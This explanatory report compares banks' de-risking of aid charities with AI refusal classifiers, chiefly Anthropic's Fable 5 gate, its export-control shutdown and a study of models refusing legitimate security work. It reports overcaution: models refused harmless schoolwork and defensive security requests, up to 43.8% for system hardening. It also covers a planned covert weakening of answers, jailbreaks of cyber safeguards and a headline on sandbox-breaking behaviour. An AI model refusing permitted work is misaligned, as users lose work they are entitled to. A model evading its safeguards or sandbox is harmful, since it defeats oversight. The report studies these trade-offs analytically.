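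More specific instructions may work better. In the Netherlands, the banking association published a guide to what banks need from non-profits, and Spencer and Alderson report that banks then lowered the risk ratings of many non-profits. Compliance officers can use such a guide, unlike a UN resolution, to decide how to handle a particular case. In the Norwegian Refugee Council's *Recommendations to address derisking of humanitarian transfers*, representatives of the financial sector make a similar request for broad exemptions that are the same across all sanctions programmes.

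Belgium has gone further and given registered non-profits a legal right to a basic bank account. That right would help a charity whose own bank wanted to drop it, but it would not oblige a correspondent bank in New York or Frankfurt to pass on the charity's money.

### What banks cannot see

The banks' caution has a reasonable basis. A compliance official at a major British bank told Gordon and colleagues that it accepted no transactions for charities working in Syria, because "we do not know who will really benefit". The bank could examine the charity that held the account, but not the money dealer who paid out the cash in Syria, the shop that sold the food or the armed group that controlled the neighbourhood.

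When fighting displaced a whole community, aid workers had to find new suppliers and money dealers quickly, and one admitted that they sometimes didn't know who they were working with. Turkey's restrictions on crossing the border also made it hard for charity managers to check how their staff in Syria were spending the money.

Interviewees described areas where militias blocked or stole aid. Five organisations admitted misleading donors by playing up their work in approved areas while sending some resources to besieged communities. They did this to reach people in desperate need, but a bank that relied on their reports would have been wrong about where the money went.

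India gave a more serious warning when it abstained on Resolution 2664. Its representative spoke of "proven instances" in which terrorist groups had exploited humanitarian exemptions, and said some groups in its region had reinvented themselves as charities to evade sanctions. The UN's summary of the speech includes no specific cases, so it is hard to judge how common this was. The other members took the risk seriously enough to order monitoring for diversion, which continues under the extension, according to the United Nations' *Unanimously Adopting Resolution 2761 (2024), Security Council Approves Continued Humanitarian Exemption* (2024).

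These are good reasons to check aid payments carefully, but they don't explain why a bank would pass one transfer and reject an identical one, or show that most of the rejected charities were unsafe. One small European bank considered 25 charities whose accounts larger banks in its country had closed, and offered accounts to 20 of them. If its judgement was sound, four-fifths of the closures were mistakes, but accepting every charity would have let in the five it was right to reject. The small bank could tell them apart because it was willing to spend staff time learning how they worked. Staff at similar banks said the big banks had automated too much of this work to save money.

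### Cash, hawala and false receipts

When banks stop a payment, charities often find another way to send the money. In the 2017 American survey, 42% of non-profits said they carried cash when they couldn't send money in time. In the 2025 survey, three of the 20 had moved to informal or personal channels such as hawala or carrying cash, and another three said they had taken every measure listed, including this one.

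Hawala moves value without moving money across the border. A charity might pay a dealer in Turkey, whose partner in Syria gives the same amount to the charity's staff, and the two dealers settle the debt later. Banks were only partly responsible for charities' use of informal channels. Hawala and carrying cash were the only practical ways to get money into much of Syria, so a charity would have needed them even if every transfer to Turkey had arrived on time. But some charities also used informal channels for parts of the route that a bank could have handled. A small organisation in Lebanon that couldn't open an account relied on hawala transfers and swaps with other charities.

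These channels are expensive and can be dangerous. Commission on transfers into Syria ranged from 2.5% to 30%. Careful charities could ask the dealers for receipts and identity documents, and some kept these records for five years. But sending passports and photographs electronically put the people in them at risk if someone intercepted the files.

Supervisors also lose track of money that leaves the banking system. A bank transfer leaves a record of the sender, the recipient and every bank on the route. Hawala dealers may keep good records too, but in a war zone they can operate unregulated, and no authority may ever see those records. Banks were trying to avoid the small share of aid that might reach a listed group, but they pushed some of the rest into channels where diversion is harder to detect.

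Some of the workarounds also made honest charities look more suspicious. One charity in Turkey had $1.2 million stuck and could move it only in payments of less than $50,000, so it needed at least 25 payments. Breaking a large sum into small payments is a standard warning sign of money laundering.

Other charities hid their use of cash. Banks were more willing to transfer money for food parcels than for cash handouts in Syria, so one charity sent cash by hawala and made out receipts for food baskets. Spencer and Alderson report that some banks close a charity's account if they learn that it uses hawala. A charity could therefore lose its account by reporting these transfers truthfully and keep it by falsifying receipts.

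## Claude Fable 5: classifiers set to block harmless requests

Aid organisations often could not find out which bank had stopped a payment, or why. The AI company Anthropic was more open about its refusal gate. When it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it announced that the gate would stop some harmless requests, that this was deliberate, and that users would get a notice each time.

Fable 5 was the most capable model Anthropic had made generally available, and the company thought that without a gate the model could do serious damage in cybersecurity and biology. A small group of vetted organisations got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted. Over the next five months Anthropic retuned Fable's gate several times and reported that it blocked far fewer requests. The gate almost certainly improved for the average user. It is much harder to tell how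 it affected the people it blocked most, or whether it began to let more dangerous requests through.

### Sorting requests into four categories

Fable 5's classifiers are separate AI systems that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and a few other subjects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Fable 5.1 describes a cybersecurity gate with two stages, much like the cascade that Allen and Hatfield built for matching names. A probe, which reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes on anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A language model trained as a classifier then examines what the probe passed on, and the gate uses both results to determine whether to block the conversation.

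After the launch, Anthropic published the four categories of cybersecurity use that the classifiers were trained to tell apart:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (breaking into a client's systems with permission), writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
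| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, investigating an attack | Allow |

Some of the boundaries are very fine. Taking malware apart to learn how it works is benign, but debugging malware is prohibited, and both users may begin by pasting in the same code. Finding a software flaw is low-risk if other widely available models could also find it, and high-risk otherwise. So the classifier has to judge how difficult a flaw is to find, and the answer can change when a competitor releases a better model.

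Biology has similar problems. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A request for help with that research could look a lot like one for help with a poison.

Anthropic defines what the biology classifier should block and allow in a set of rules it calls a constitution. It uses the rules to develop training data, trains the classifier on that data, and tests the result. Mistakes therefore take longer to correct than in a bank, which can whitelist a customer in minutes. Anthropic can add an exception to the rules, but it has to retrain and test the classifier to find out whether the exception works.

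### The safety margin

A classifier that blocked only the requests it rated as dangerous would miss some dangerous ones, because it makes mistakes and people try to evade it. Anthropic therefore also blocks a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls the safety margin. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a request "has to look very clearly safe" to get through, and that the margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier model.

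If the classifier slightly underestimates how dangerous a request is, the request may still fall within the margin and be blocked. The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. A weak jailbreak may unblock only requests in the margin, most of which are harmless.

A bank does much the same when it lowers its match threshold, but its reviewers then release most of the payments it stops.

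The margin also makes the error figures harder to interpret, because Anthropic's system card defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". Fable 5's gate is meant to block penetration testing even when the client has given written permission, so Anthropic doesn't count those blocks as false positives, although the tester is innocent by any ordinary standard. By the same definition, TransUnion could have reported no false positives, because its software was meant to flag everyone called Sergio Ramirez.

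### A weaker model instead of a refusal

When a classifier blocks a request in one of Anthropic's apps, the user gets a notice and an answer from an older model, originally Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic argued at launch that an answer from Opus was "a far better experience than an outright refusal". European banks did something similar when they sent flagged instant payments as regular transfers.

How much the user loses depends on the question. A pupil who asks about natural selection will get a good answer from Opus 4.8, but a security engineer looking for a subtle flaw may lose all the benefit of using Fable 5. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, because the classifiers fired consistently in all the company's tests of cyber capability.

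Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 explains that a developer who connects a program directly to the model gets only a block and a reason for it, unless the developer has set up a fallback. An unexpected block may stop an automated job.

The fallback also affects Anthropic's incentives. The company loses less goodwill from a wrongful block if the user still gets a decent answer, so it can set its classifiers to block more broadly than if every block were a refusal.

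### Five months of retuning

| Date in 2026 | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launched, with almost all biology queries blocked | Fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions |
| 1 July | New cybersecurity classifier | More false alarms in routine coding, no figure given |
| 7 August | New biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity |
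| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

The launch figure is an upper limit on wrongful fallbacks, since some of the sessions with a fallback must have involved people with bad intentions, though probably very few. If 5% of all sessions had a fallback and no more than one session in 2,000 was malicious, then at least 99% of the sessions with a fallback were innocent.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who liked the model and had joined Anthropic the month before, noticed the false alarms and called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

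Fable 5 went offline on 12 June because of a government export control order and returned in July with a new classifier. Anthropic had trained the classifier in response to a report of a way around its cybersecurity safeguards, and it blocks that method more than 99% of the time. Anthropic admitted that it would also flag harmless requests more often "during routine coding and debugging tasks". Anthropic classes debugging as benign, so these flags were errors by its own definition.

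In August Anthropic rewrote the rules for biology, describing harmless uses in much more detail, and retrained the classifier. People could now ask Fable 5 about their lab results or symptoms, or get help with a biology course, with far fewer interruptions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

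ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports the 60% reduction in September. Some of it may come from a change in policy rather than better judgement. Fable 5.1 lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 restricted and Opus 5 already allowed. It still blocks searches of compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need because they often lack the source code. The system card compares Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 "at launch", so the reduction may be different for someone who had been using the stricter July classifier.

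In early testing in three Anthropic products, cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40% with Fable 5.2, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Ignoring the small categories, these percentages average 55% only if cybersecurity accounted for about three-quarters of the blocks under Fable 5.1 (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%). Programmers and security staff were therefore probably blocked much more often than biologists, although a coding tool also has many more of them as users.

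If Fable 5 had 100 biology fallbacks at launch, the August change would leave 15. Fable 5.1 kept Fable 5's biology safeguards, presumably in their August form, so a further 40% cut would leave nine. The cybersecurity changes can't be combined this way, because the July increase has no figure and the September reduction is in false positives, while the November one is in all blocks.

A percentage reduction also doesn't show how many blocks remain. If biology fallbacks affected 2% of sessions at launch, cutting them to 9% of that level would leave 0.18% of sessions affected. If they affected 0.2%, the same cut would leave 0.018%. Anthropic announced an overall rate at launch and then mostly reductions.

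### Fifteen out of fifteen in high-school biology

An independent test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, adds results for particular subjects to the launch average. It gave Fable 5 the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice exam questions, one at a time through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Fable 5's gate blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36%, while Opus 4.8 answered all of them.

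| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about which sensory system detects chemicals, with taste, hearing and smell as the options.

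The overall figure of 36% means little because it depends on which subjects were tested. Testing only the four subjects where the gate fired would have given 72%, and only the other four, zero. None of these figures is comparable with Anthropic's 5%, which is a share of sessions on whatever subjects users brought.

The results for each subject are more useful, but 15 questions is a small sample, and the first 15 on a list are not a random one. Even with random sampling, 15 blocks out of 15 would be consistent with a true rate as low as 78%, and none out of 15 with a rate as high as 22%. The gate blocked high-school biology more often than virology, which is the test's most striking result but may be a coincidence. If the gate were equally likely to block questions in both subjects, a gap this large would still appear about one time in ten.

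The test also used only one program at one point in time. It is undated, but the results are consistent with how the gate worked before the August change, and a repeat today would probably find far fewer blocks in biology.

The main finding, that the gate was blocking ordinary schoolwork, still holds. The test describes this as a "mis-fire", but Anthropic had said at launch that most biology and chemistry requests would go to the weaker model. The company chose to block nearly the whole category until it could distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones. That is closer to de-risking than to a matching error, and as with de-risking, almost everyone blocked within the category is innocent.

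The zero for computer security also needs careful interpretation, because the questions tested knowledge, while the cybersecurity classifiers mainly assess what a user is trying to do. Security researchers complained that the gate blocked simple tasks such as analysing code, according to *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, an article on the French site Developpez. The zero is consistent with these complaints, since the gate can allow exam questions about computer security and still block practical work.

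The testers didn't get a fallback either. Claude Code returned an error message that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy. That message might reasonably offend someone with a harmless request, such as a teacher preparing a worksheet on giraffes.

### Errors by user and profession

The subject test suggests that Fable 5's fallbacks were heavily concentrated among certain users. A philosopher could have used the model all summer without a fallback, while a biology teacher would have had one in almost every session about work.

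An average over sessions does not show this difference. If biologists and biology students accounted for 2% of sessions and the gate interrupted all of those sessions, Anthropic could still truthfully say that more than 95% of sessions had no fallback. The company does not break down its headline figures by user or profession, though it could presumably do so at least by user from its own records.

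The average fallback rate can also drop even if the classifier hasn't changed. A toxicologist who has learned that Fable won't answer questions about toxins may go straight to Opus or to another company's model, and those sessions then disappear from Fable's figures.

One of Anthropic's measurements comes closer to a true false positive rate. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity-related traffic from two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. It then measured how many each model's gate would block. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5.

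This method starts from innocent cases, as the Swedish supervisor's test of unlisted names did. Because the traffic came from older models, it could also include people who had given up on Fable. The method's weakness is that a language model applying Anthropic's own policy decided which sessions were innocent. Penetration testers' sessions would probably not have qualified as purely defensive, so the test can't show how often the gate blocks them.

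### Did more dangerous requests get through?

A fall in blocks is clearly an improvement only if the classifiers aren't missing more harmful requests. As in the Havin Bank example, Anthropic may have moved the threshold or improved the classifiers.

In biology, Anthropic seems to have both improved the matcher and changed the threshold. It says the August classifier had become better at telling harmless queries from dual-use ones, and its diagram shows the boundary moving so that the gate allows more of the safety margin. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. It didn't give a miss rate from before or after the change, so outsiders can't tell how much protection it gave up, if any.

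There is more evidence on cybersecurity. At launch, Anthropic reported that the classifiers stopped every offensive task in tests where nobody tried to evade them. In a harder test, an automated attacker had 400 turns to get help with an offensive task, and could go back and try another approach whenever the gate blocked it. The attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8, according to SC Media. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreaks on more realistic ones. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour. Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one, however.

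These results are a good reason to believe the launch gate was strong, but they are less useful for judging the retuning. Fable 5.1 scored at or near 100% on Anthropic's test of known harmful examples, and a test with scores that high can't reveal much about small differences between versions. Anthropic also says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. That may well be right, but the most informative figure would be each version's miss rate on a difficult test, reported with the change in wrongful blocks. Real misuse would be even better evidence, but a developer, like a bank, can only count the misses that somebody later discovers.

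### The safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5's gate also covered work on building frontier AI models, such as the infrastructure for training them. Anthropic feared that this work would speed up other developers whose models might pose similar risks without comparable safeguards. At first, this part of the gate gave no notice and no fallback.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi quotes the original system card, where Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful, for example by altering the user's prompt or steering the model's internal activity. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

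The two percentages show that a gate can affect few requests overall but a large share of those from a few organisations. If those organisations sent 0.1% of all traffic, around 30% of their requests would have received a weakened answer. AI companies use these models heavily, so they probably sent more than 0.1% of traffic, which would make the affected share of their requests lower than 30% but still far above 0.03%.

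The disclosure was in a 319-page system card, and AI researchers found it within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the critics included safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, said the policy painted Anthropic "clearly as anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI safety was an excuse for monopolistic behaviour.

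Anthropic reversed the policy almost immediately. A spokesperson told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff," and by 11 June the system card described a visible fallback to Opus instead. *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* (Dent, 2026) covered the reversal the same day.

There is a reasonable argument for hiding blocks, because a visible one lets evaders see which wording failed and keep rewording the request until something gets through. A developer that shows its blocks may need a wider safety margin to compensate, which stops more innocent people. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers.

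The case against secretly weakening answers is stronger. A user who sees a block can rephrase the request, complain or switch to another model, but one who gets a deliberately weakened answer may rely on it. Everyone else who gets a poor answer has to wonder whether it was deliberate. Sandra Cortez had a similar problem when TransUnion left its sanctions alert off her own copy of her credit report.

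Hidden blocks would also have been almost impossible to check from outside, and nobody outside Anthropic could have confirmed the 0.03%. The test with 120 exam questions counted error messages. If Fable 5 had given worse answers about giraffes instead of showing an error, it would have looked like it was bad at biology.

### Releasing early with a broad gate

Anthropic defends the false positives by saying that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by "weeks or months". This estimate looks fair, since the improved classifier arrived just over eight weeks after the launch.

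The fallback to Opus 4.8 strengthens the argument. A biology teacher who would otherwise have used Opus 4.8 still got it for biology, and got Fable 5 for everything else. Holding the model back until August would have kept it from programmers and philosophers without giving the teacher anything. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to hurry, having filed confidentially for a stock market listing just over a week before the launch, but that doesn't make the comparison wrong.

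The critics mostly attacked the limits on AI research, but their objections apply to the rest of the gate too. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while restricting others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, argued that concentrating these abilities slows scientific progress. So a researcher who falls back to Opus may be no worse off than before the launch, but is at a disadvantage to anyone with the full model.

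Anthropic's launch announcement supports this objection. Anthropic said Mythos 5 had helped its protein design experts speed up parts of drug design by around ten times. Outside researchers who asked Fable 5 for the same help got Opus 4.8 instead.

The argument from early release also gets weaker the longer a block lasts. It is strong for school biology and questions about lab results, which Anthropic largely unblocked within about two months. But Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and most biology research. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) tells organisations that do this work to apply for Mythos access. Five months of better classifiers had changed little for them, because Anthropic never meant the gate to let their requests through.

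## The June 2026 export control order: a limit on foreign nationals that shut out every user

For 18 days in June 2026, the US government restricted who could use Fable 5, separately from Anthropic's own blocks on certain requests. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unless Anthropic obtained a licence. The order still allowed Americans in the United States to use both models, but Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American, so it switched off both for everyone.

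### From a jailbreak report to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive raised this with White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else, and then with the Treasury secretary.

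At 1 p.m. the next day, officials phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic left them up. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m.

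The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its central requirement, a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located".

Nationality seems to have entered the dispute only with this letter. On the phone, officials had wanted the models withdrawn for everyone. Export law lets the Commerce Department control what companies supply to foreigners but not what Americans use at home, so a ban on foreigners was the closest it could come to a recall. Officials may have expected the ban to make the models unavailable to Americans too.

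### Who counted as foreign

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the legal term "foreign person" excludes citizens and lawful permanent residents of the United States but includes companies incorporated abroad. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that export rules also treat refugees and people granted asylum like citizens. Giving controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil is a "deemed export" to that person's home country, so giving it to a Canadian on a work visa in Seattle counts as exporting it to Canada.

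Whether someone could use Fable 5 therefore depended on their immigration status and location, not just their citizenship. A French engineer with a green card could use it, but a French colleague on a work visa could not. The letter also covered every foreign destination, so an American working in Paris was barred too. Anthropic would have needed to know each user's location and immigration status, and it had no reason to have collected the latter.

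### Why Anthropic shut out everyone

The order took effect immediately, and each way of keeping some users had a problem:

1. **Apply for licences.** Anthropic could do this, but it had to keep foreign persons out until the department approved them.
2. **Block foreign internet addresses.** This would miss every foreign person living in the United States, and anyone abroad who disguised their location.
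3. **Ask users to declare their status.** Honest foreigners would leave, and a foreign intelligence officer would tick the box.
4. **Check documents.** Anthropic had no system for doing this at scale. Many people also reach its models through an employer's software, where Anthropic sees the employer's account and not the person typing. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised business customers to work out which of their own staff were foreign nationals with direct or indirect access.
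5. **Challenge the order.** Anthropic would have had a decent case. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points to three official opinions, still on the department's website, that remote use of software is not an export. But a court would take days at least, and Anthropic would risk penalties in the meantime.

Even a good check would have left Anthropic exposed to large penalties. Suppose a million people in the United States use Fable 5, 50,000 of them foreign persons, and Anthropic builds a check overnight that is right 99% of the time. The check would let through 500 foreign persons and wrongly shut out 9,500 lawful users. The Export Control Reform Act sets a maximum civil penalty, before adjusting for inflation, of $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. At $300,000 each, one violation for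 each foreign person let through would come to $150 million.

Regulators probably wouldn't demand anything like that from a company that had tried to comply. But Lutnick's letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The US Department of Justice explains in a court filing that wilfully violating an export control order is a crime. Because the letter named both models, a company that relied on a check it knew would miss some foreign nationals would have found it harder to call its violations accidental.

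Switching everything off guaranteed no violations. In the example, it also shut out all 950,000 people whom the order allowed to keep their access, a false positive rate of 100%. These lawful users made up 95% of everyone excluded in the United States.

This reasoning is very strong for the first evening but weaker for the third week. By then, Anthropic could perhaps have readmitted some American companies that vouched for their staff. It may not have thought such a system worth building. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and hoped to reverse it quickly, and a service for Americans only would still have excluded many of its customers and some of its own employees.

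### Who lost access

Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The model had been out for three days, so the figure presumably includes everyone who had access, whether or not they used it. Users kept access to Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, so most people lost an improvement they had only just received.

The order expressly covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a control could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government.

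Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers, had Canadian developers working from Canada. It sued the US government on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). In the complaint, quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion says that Anthropic "took no independent action to restrict Legion's access". That is accurate for the Canadian developers, but the order did not require Anthropic to cut off Legion's American staff in the United States. However, Anthropic had no quick way to block the Canadians without also blocking the Americans.

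Some of the excluded users were defending computer systems. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The think tank CEPA argues that an order meant to stop cyberattacks hurt defenders.

### The case for the order

Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. According to Anthropic, his letter included no details of the evidence. In Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), White House adviser David Sacks says the government acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Sacks thought a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon was serious by definition, and pointed out that Anthropic itself had lobbied for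 Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

Another official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, agreed that advanced AI hacking was a national security matter but worried about putting American companies and allies at a disadvantage (CyberScoop, *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration’s Anthropic order*, 2026).

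The best argument for acting so broadly is that the government could restore access within weeks but couldn't undo an attack. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026), an export lawyer's commentary, sets out this view, in which the conservative move is to stop the export first and settle the technical merits later.

Whether the jailbreak justified this order depends on how much it gave attackers that they didn't already have. Anthropic tested several other models and found that every one could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, and Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, stopping foreigners from using Fable 5 for this task protected almost nobody. Anthropic had an interest in the result, and the test doesn't rule out that the same jailbreak could have unlocked something worse, though the government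 has published no evidence that it did.

Foreign nationals were also a poor match for the danger. Anthropic already blocked access from inside China, so nearly all the people the order newly excluded were somewhere else. If Anthropic had kept Americans online, a Chinese intelligence officer could still have borrowed an American's account. The authorities cited in the letter included a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, and Mayer Brown calls its use against every foreign person "without precedent". The government widened the exclusion from hostile intelligence services to all foreigners, and Anthropic then extended it to everyone.

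Some people suspected that a grudge against Anthropic was behind the order. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company earlier in the year over limits on military use, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as vindication. Sacks denied any connection. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). He also said the order had not needed review by other agencies.

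Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked whether the department had tested other developers' models against the same standard and who would decide when to restore access.

### A list of employers instead of a nationality check

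The first people to get access back worked for organisations on a government list. On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for the listed organisations "and their foreign national employees", and for Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies.

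Access now depended on whether a user's organisation was listed, which Anthropic could check, rather than on the user's nationality, which it couldn't. A Canadian at a listed company could use Mythos 5, but in practice an American at an unlisted one could not. The method suited Mythos, which had always gone to a small number of vetted organisations. It could hardly have worked for Fable 5, which anyone could sign up for.

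Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic retrained its classifier, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes him citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. He kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, notes that the withdrawal letter set no criteria for reimposing it and promised no hearing or appeal.

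### Standing bans on countries and owners

Anthropic also chooses to exclude some people permanently. It offers its models only in the countries and regions on a published list, which does not include China. A developer can enforce such a list easily, though imperfectly, because a person's internet address, phone number and payment card suggest where they are. These don't show citizenship, so years of blocking countries had not prepared Anthropic for the June order.

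A Chinese company could also get around a location limit by setting up a subsidiary in Singapore and signing up from there. In September 2025 Anthropic closed this route by barring any company, wherever it operated, that was more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions. Anthropic said in its announcement that the law in such places can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It also feared that these companies would use its models in military work, or to train competing models on Claude's answers.

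Anthropic's rule resembles OFAC's, which treats a company as sanctioned if listed parties own 50% or more of it. But OFAC's rule depends on named parties whom a government has accused of something, while Anthropic's depends on where the parent company is headquartered. Anthropic can therefore exclude a Singapore games studio without suspecting anyone who works there.

The announcement didn't say how many customers would lose access. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the lost revenue would be in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, which suggests that some of those customers were large.

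A case from spring 2026 shows how open to dispute such links can be. Herrera and Nolan report that the US government asked Anthropic to cut off a telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and Anthropic quickly did. Press accounts identified the company as SK Telecom, a South Korean firm that officials suspected of ties to China. SK Telecom said there was "no basis" for linking it with China. Suspected ties are much harder for a company to disprove than a majority shareholding, which it can refute with its share register.

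### How close this comes to de-risking

On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic avoided a penalty by dropping everyone, as the bank with 10,000 risky customers did in the earlier example. Its motives were quite different from Barclays'. Anthropic gave up its newest product, and its staff met officials almost daily to get it back, while Barclays spent eleven months trying to get rid of Dahabshiil, a customer in a line of business that earned the bank too little. Officials could end Anthropic's suspension with a single letter because a government decision had caused it. They could not have reopened the remittance accounts that way, because no official had ordered the banks to close them. Users also had Opus 4.8 and other companies' models to turn to, whereas Dahabshiil faced closure without a bank.

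The September 2025 rule is closer to de-risking. Anthropic adopted it without a government order, it has no end date, and it turns away whole companies because of a category they belong to. Anthropic gave up revenue by adopting the rule, so low profits are an unlikely motive, but the effect on the games studio is the same whatever the motive was.

Export controls can also lead a company to exclude people even when it has their documents. In 2023 the Justice Department accused SpaceX of refusing to hire refugees and people granted asylum, Wilson Sonsini reports. The company had said publicly that export rules allowed it to hire only citizens and permanent residents, but the rules treat refugees and people granted asylum the same way. The department dropped the case in 2025 without a ruling on the accusation.

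## Security professionals refused by AI models, and verified access as a remedy

In June 2026 Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, but since April it had been checking the identity of one small group, security professionals whose work its models kept blocking. OpenAI had started a similar programme in February. A penetration tester and a criminal can ask an AI model for the same thing, and a tester who explains that the client has given permission may be even more likely to get a refusal.

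### Refusals at a student competition

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers authorised by the organisers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study from the data company Scale AI, measured how often three AI models refused 2,390 requests for help taken from the competition. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%. The table combines the three models' results. "Attack words" are 11 terms such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell".

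| Requests | Refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| With an attack word | 30.5% |
| Without one | 11.2% |
| Claiming authorisation | 21.8% |
| Not claiming it | 11.6% |
| System hardening (making a computer's settings safer) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

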